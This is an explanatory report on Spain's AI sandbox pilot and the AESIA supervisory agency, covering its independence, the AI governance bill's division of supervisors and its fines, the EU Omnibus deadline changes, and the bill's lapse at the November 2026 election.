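The ministry calls the project both Europe's first AI sandbox and the first in the EU. The claim about Europe is wrong if "AI sandbox" means any scheme in which a regulator helps companies with AI. Spain chose its participants in April 2025, but Norway's data protection authority took the first projects into its AI sandbox in 2021, and Britain's medicines regulator launched AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices, in 2024.

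The claim that Spain's AI sandbox was the first in the EU needs a qualification. The earlier schemes in Norway and Britain were outside the EU, but France's data protection authority, the CNIL, devoted a sandbox round to AI in public services in 2023. These earlier schemes dealt mainly with data protection or medical device rules. Spain tested the requirements of the AI Act across several sectors, and it has a much stronger claim to be the first EU country to do that. A workshop paper from FARI, an AI institute in Brussels, makes a similar distinction between regulatory sandboxes in fields such as privacy, which already existed, and their use under EU AI law, which is new.

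Other countries can learn from Spain's training and guides, but the sandbox did not test the Act's protection from fines because the Spanish decree did not offer it.

According to the ministry, a representative of the Commission's AI Office, which helps to enforce the Act, praised the sandbox's pioneering role at the closing event. The Commission had supported the pilot from the beginning, so this praise is not an outside evaluation.

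*Unboxing the Complexity of the AI Regulatory Sandboxes Ecosystem*, an academic paper, warns that separate national sandboxes could interpret the rules differently and let companies choose the most lenient authority. It recommends joint sandboxes between countries, and sandboxes that cover both AI and cybersecurity compliance. Spain's pilot covered cybersecurity as one of the Act's requirements, and the ministry expected one French organisation among the participants. The ministry also kept the pilot open to other member states, but named none that joined in its closing announcement.

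## The supervisory agency and the unfinished AI law, 2021 to 2026

### How AESIA came about

SEDIA ran the sandbox as a temporary project, and AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, was to take on permanent supervision. Parliament first authorised the agency in the budget law of December 2021, eight months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The start-up law of December 2022 provided for the agency's creation and also gave the sandbox its legal basis. That month the government chose A Coruña as the agency's seat, and the city council offered a building.

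The cabinet approved the agency's statute in August 2023, under an urgent procedure. According to BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), the government expected the Act to require a national supervisor and wanted one ready in advance. AESIA began work in June 2024, two months before the Act entered into force. Alberto Gago succeeded its first director, Ignasi Belda, well before Belda's five-year term was due to end.

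SEDIA was to pay for the agency's first year from a €5 million credit in the 2023 state budget. The credit belonged to programme 467G, which the court of audit criticised for underspending. AESIA's *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024) planned 23 posts for the first year and 41 from 2024. It estimated costs of €1.4 million for 2023 and exactly €5 million for 2024, which suggests that the planners worked to a fixed sum. Staff accounted for half of the 2024 estimate, and studies and technical work for nearly a quarter.

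The plan was for the unit responsible for inspections and penalty cases to start with three people: a head, a specialist and a secretary. The agency expected to need incentives to persuade officials to move to A Coruña.

AESIA's known work has been mostly advisory. It took part in the sandbox and published the 16 guides. In September 2026 it received delegations from Poland and Lithuania that wanted to learn from its experience, according to esRadio's *La Aesia recibe en La Coruña a delegaciones de Polonia y Lituania* (2026). The same month, its director rejected the idea that AI was out of control but called for more transparency and responsibility, according to Europa Press' *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (2026). The 2024 plan also included an AI safety institute, which would study technical and systemic risks with similar institutes abroad.

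### Is it independent?

The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. AESIA has its own legal personality and assets, and its statute provides for "technical independence", based on the expertise and professionalism of its staff. But the Secretary of State who heads SEDIA is also AESIA's president, who proposes the director and can issue the guidelines needed for the agency's work.

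The governing board gives SEDIA further influence. Under the 2024 plan, it has 14 members. Seven are the Secretary of State, four officials from the digital ministry, the director and an outside expert appointed by SEDIA. The other seven come from other ministries. The Secretary of State has the casting vote, so the first seven can prevail even if every other ministry disagrees. Consumer groups and trade unions have no reserved seats.

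SEDIA and AESIA also have conflicting tasks. SEDIA pays companies to adopt AI, and AESIA's statute charges it with stimulating the AI market as well as supervising it. The 2024 plan added a certification centre inside AESIA to carry out conformity assessments. SEDIA would approve and oversee the centre, even though SEDIA's head chairs AESIA, and AESIA would police the systems the centre had certified. The plan gives the centre "functional independence", but AESIA's director would still be responsible for both certification and supervision.

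AESIA's attachment to a ministry does not in itself break the Act's general rule on independence, which concerns how an authority uses its powers. The weakness is that AESIA's statute does not ban political instructions. For AI used in policing, border control, justice and elections, the Act requires the supervisor to be a data protection authority or have equivalent independence. AESIA in its present form does not appear to meet this stricter standard.

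The government responded in its AI governance bill by giving most of these sensitive areas to other bodies and promising to reform AESIA. Within six months of the law's entry into force, the government would have to propose new rules for the agency. These would have to guarantee its full independence, forbid instructions from any public or private body, limit the grounds for dismissing its directors, and ensure sufficient staff and money.

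The promise was substantial but incomplete. The bill set a six-month deadline for starting the reform, although its preamble describes this as the deadline for completing it. The bill also left AESIA's new legal form open, citing an article of Spanish administrative law that covers both state agencies, which AESIA already is, and independent authorities such as the AEPD. The guarantees suggest an independent authority.

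### The AI governance bill

The cabinet approved a first draft of the bill on 11 March 2025. The EU's AI Act required member states to have their authorities and penalty rules in place by 2 August 2025, but the bill did not reach Congress until June 2026. Congress sent it to the committee on the economy, trade and digital transformation and set 30 June as the deadline for amendments. A few provisions, on police use of biometric identification and on elections, needed the absolute majority that Spain requires for organic laws.

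The text that the Congreso de los Diputados published gave SEDIA a permanent role. Its Directorate-General for AI would be the notifying authority for Annex III systems, with technical help from the national accreditation body, ENAC. SEDIA would also propose which authority should supervise any newly regulated use of AI, and the cabinet would decide. AESIA would supervise that use until then.

AESIA would be the main market surveillance authority and Spain's single point of contact with the Commission and other member states. It would receive complaints on behalf of all the authorities, publish the penalties they impose and chair a committee to coordinate them. If a product regulator lacked the means to supervise AI, AESIA could temporarily take over.

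The bill divided supervision by use:

| AI system | Authority under the bill |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | AESIA |
| A bank's credit scoring | Bank of Spain |
| Pricing of life and health insurance | Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds |
| Border control, migration and asylum | AEPD |
| Police systems, such as tools for evaluating evidence | General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) |
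| Systems that help judges interpret the law | CGPJ |
| Medical devices and machinery | The existing authority for each product |
| Systems meant to influence voters | AESIA, after its reform |

The last row differs from the March 2025 draft, which assigned supervision of election systems to the Central Electoral Board. The June 2026 bill moved it to AESIA, but only once the agency's new legal rules took effect. The government thus accepted that AESIA needed stronger guarantees before it could supervise AI in elections.

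One product could have several supervisors. For example, the AEPD would supervise Herta Security's face-recognition software in a shopping centre, while the CGPJ, the council that governs the judiciary, would supervise it if the police used it. Police biometric systems may also need an outside conformity assessment before use, which the CGPJ would have to carry out itself.

The government defended the division on grounds of expertise, and the Act itself gives financial supervisors and product regulators a role. But coordination would be difficult because the committee's decisions would not bind the CGPJ or the independent authorities. AESIA therefore could not settle a disagreement with the AEPD over similar biometric systems.

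### Penalties

Chapter V set these maximum fines:

| Infringement | Maximum amount | Maximum share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Selling or using a banned system | €35 million | 7% |
| Failing to report a serious incident | €15 million | 3% |
| Most breaches of the duties for high-risk systems | €7.5 million | 1% |
| Minor breaches, such as giving incomplete information | €500,000 | 0.5% |

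The higher of the two limits applies to large companies, but the authority can use the lower one for start-ups and small and medium-sized firms. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion that sold hiring software without a conformity assessment could be fined up to €20 million. For a provider with a turnover of €4 million, the limit could be €40,000. Either provider could halve its fine by admitting responsibility, paying early and not appealing.

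The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most failures by providers and deployers, which would be €60 million for the larger company in the example. The Spanish bill reserved that level for unreported serious incidents and set lower limits for most other failures. The government had announced a minimum fine of €7.5 million for banned practices with the 2025 draft, but the bill dropped it.

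Authorities could also order a company to withdraw or disconnect a system that caused a serious incident and posed an unacceptable or serious risk. They would have 18 months to decide a serious case and nine months for a minor one. A company that corrected a minor breach and admitted responsibility could receive an unpublished warning.

### A new sandbox

The bill would make AESIA responsible for the national sandbox that the AI Act requires, and it would repeal the decree that established SEDIA's pilot. Other competent authorities could open additional sandboxes in their own fields. The bodies that protect fundamental rights would take part in coordination where relevant, and the authority in charge would have to publish annual reports.

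The preamble justified the repeal by citing the obligation to create a *new* sandbox. The government therefore did not treat the pilot as fulfilling Spain's duty under the Act. The new sandbox would include the Act's protection from fines.

### Objections to the bill

The bill would have given more powers to the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority. ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the agency was nevertheless concerned about the text and thought society should be "vigilant".

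One weakness of the bill is that someone who complains about an AI system would not become a party to any resulting penalty case, even if the system had harmed them. Anyone could file a complaint with AESIA, which would have ten working days to forward it to the right authority. The government replied that complaints serve to detect breaches of market rules, while people keep their separate rights under consumer, employment and data protection law. This is a fair answer on compensation, but it does less for a rejected job applicant who wants to challenge an authority's decision to close the case, even though the authority would have to give reasons.

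Public bodies would not pay fines. The supervisor could declare an infringement, issue a warning and order corrections, and officials might still face disciplinary action. The AI Act lets each country decide whether to fine public bodies, and a fine would largely move money from one public budget to another. Police forces, border authorities and benefit offices use some of the most sensitive systems, so enforcement would depend heavily on whether they obeyed the supervisor's orders.

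The bill required state bodies to publish information about the AI they use and to appoint an AI officer. It exempted systems for detecting fraud in benefits and social security contributions, and kept the tax authority's fraud-control systems secret. The government argued that disclosure could help people evade the controls. This risk justifies hiding the exact selection rules, but it is a weaker reason for hiding that an office uses such a system, since someone could lose a benefit because of a wrong result.

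### Can AESIA already impose fines?

Sources disagree on whether AESIA can already impose fines. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reports that the agency has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. AESIA's *Información Institucional* also lists the AI Act's inspection and penalty functions among the agency's responsibilities. But the preamble of the bill says that only a law passed by parliament, or a rule of equal rank, can define infringements, grade penalties and assign the power to impose them.

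The date in the press report comes from the Act's chapter on penalties, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. That chapter sets maximum fines but requires each member state to write the rules for imposing them, and Spain had not done so. AESIA's statute lets it impose penalties as European law provides, but the statute is a royal decree and so does not meet the condition in the preamble. The start-up law, which authorised the agency, does not list AI infringements.

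AESIA seems to have a general mandate to supervise and penalise, but not yet a secure legal basis for a fine. It could argue that the Act describes the banned practices precisely enough to enforce them directly, but a fined company could cite the government's own statement that an act of parliament was necessary. No AESIA fine or formal penalty case under the Act has come to light, which is consistent with this reading, although the agency may have opened cases without announcing them.

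The AEPD, by contrast, can already act under data protection law. In September 2026 it warned a company that was considering an AI tool to screen CVs, according to the AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026). The bill assigned hiring software to AESIA. In October the AEPD warned two town councils about plans for video surveillance with AI functions (AEPD, 2026). The AEPD may for now be Spain's most active supervisor of AI systems that process personal data.

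### New deadlines and a lapsed bill

The EU changed the timetable while the bill was in Congress. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* gives the main changes:

| Obligation | Old date | New date |
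|---|---|---|
| Annex III high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I high-risk systems, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one national sandbox in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Official EU and Spanish sources are consistent with these dates. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect. The November guide for public bodies, *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026), notes that the Omnibus extended some deadlines.

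The extension gives Spain more time to organise the supervision of high-risk systems. The Act's original bans already apply, however, and Spain still lacks its own penalty rules for them. The Omnibus also added a new banned practice, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The Spanish bill's article on banned practices refers only to the original eight, so any future version will need to add the new one.

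The government's AI bill was still pending when parliament was dissolved for the general election of 29 November 2026. Spanish electoral law sets the vote for the 54th day after the dissolution decree, which puts the dissolution on 6 October. Under the rules of Congress, pending bills lapse when the chamber dissolves, so the government's proposal would have to start again.

The conservative People's Party (PP) won the election and has a majority together with Vox, a party further to the right. It is unclear what the PP intends to do with AESIA or SEDIA. The caretaker government cannot send bills to parliament, so a new AI bill from the government must wait until the next government takes office.

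AESIA survives because its legal basis is the start-up law and its own statute, but the promised guarantees of independence lapsed with the bill. Unless the next government changes the statute, its Secretary of State for digitalisation and AI will automatically become the agency's president.
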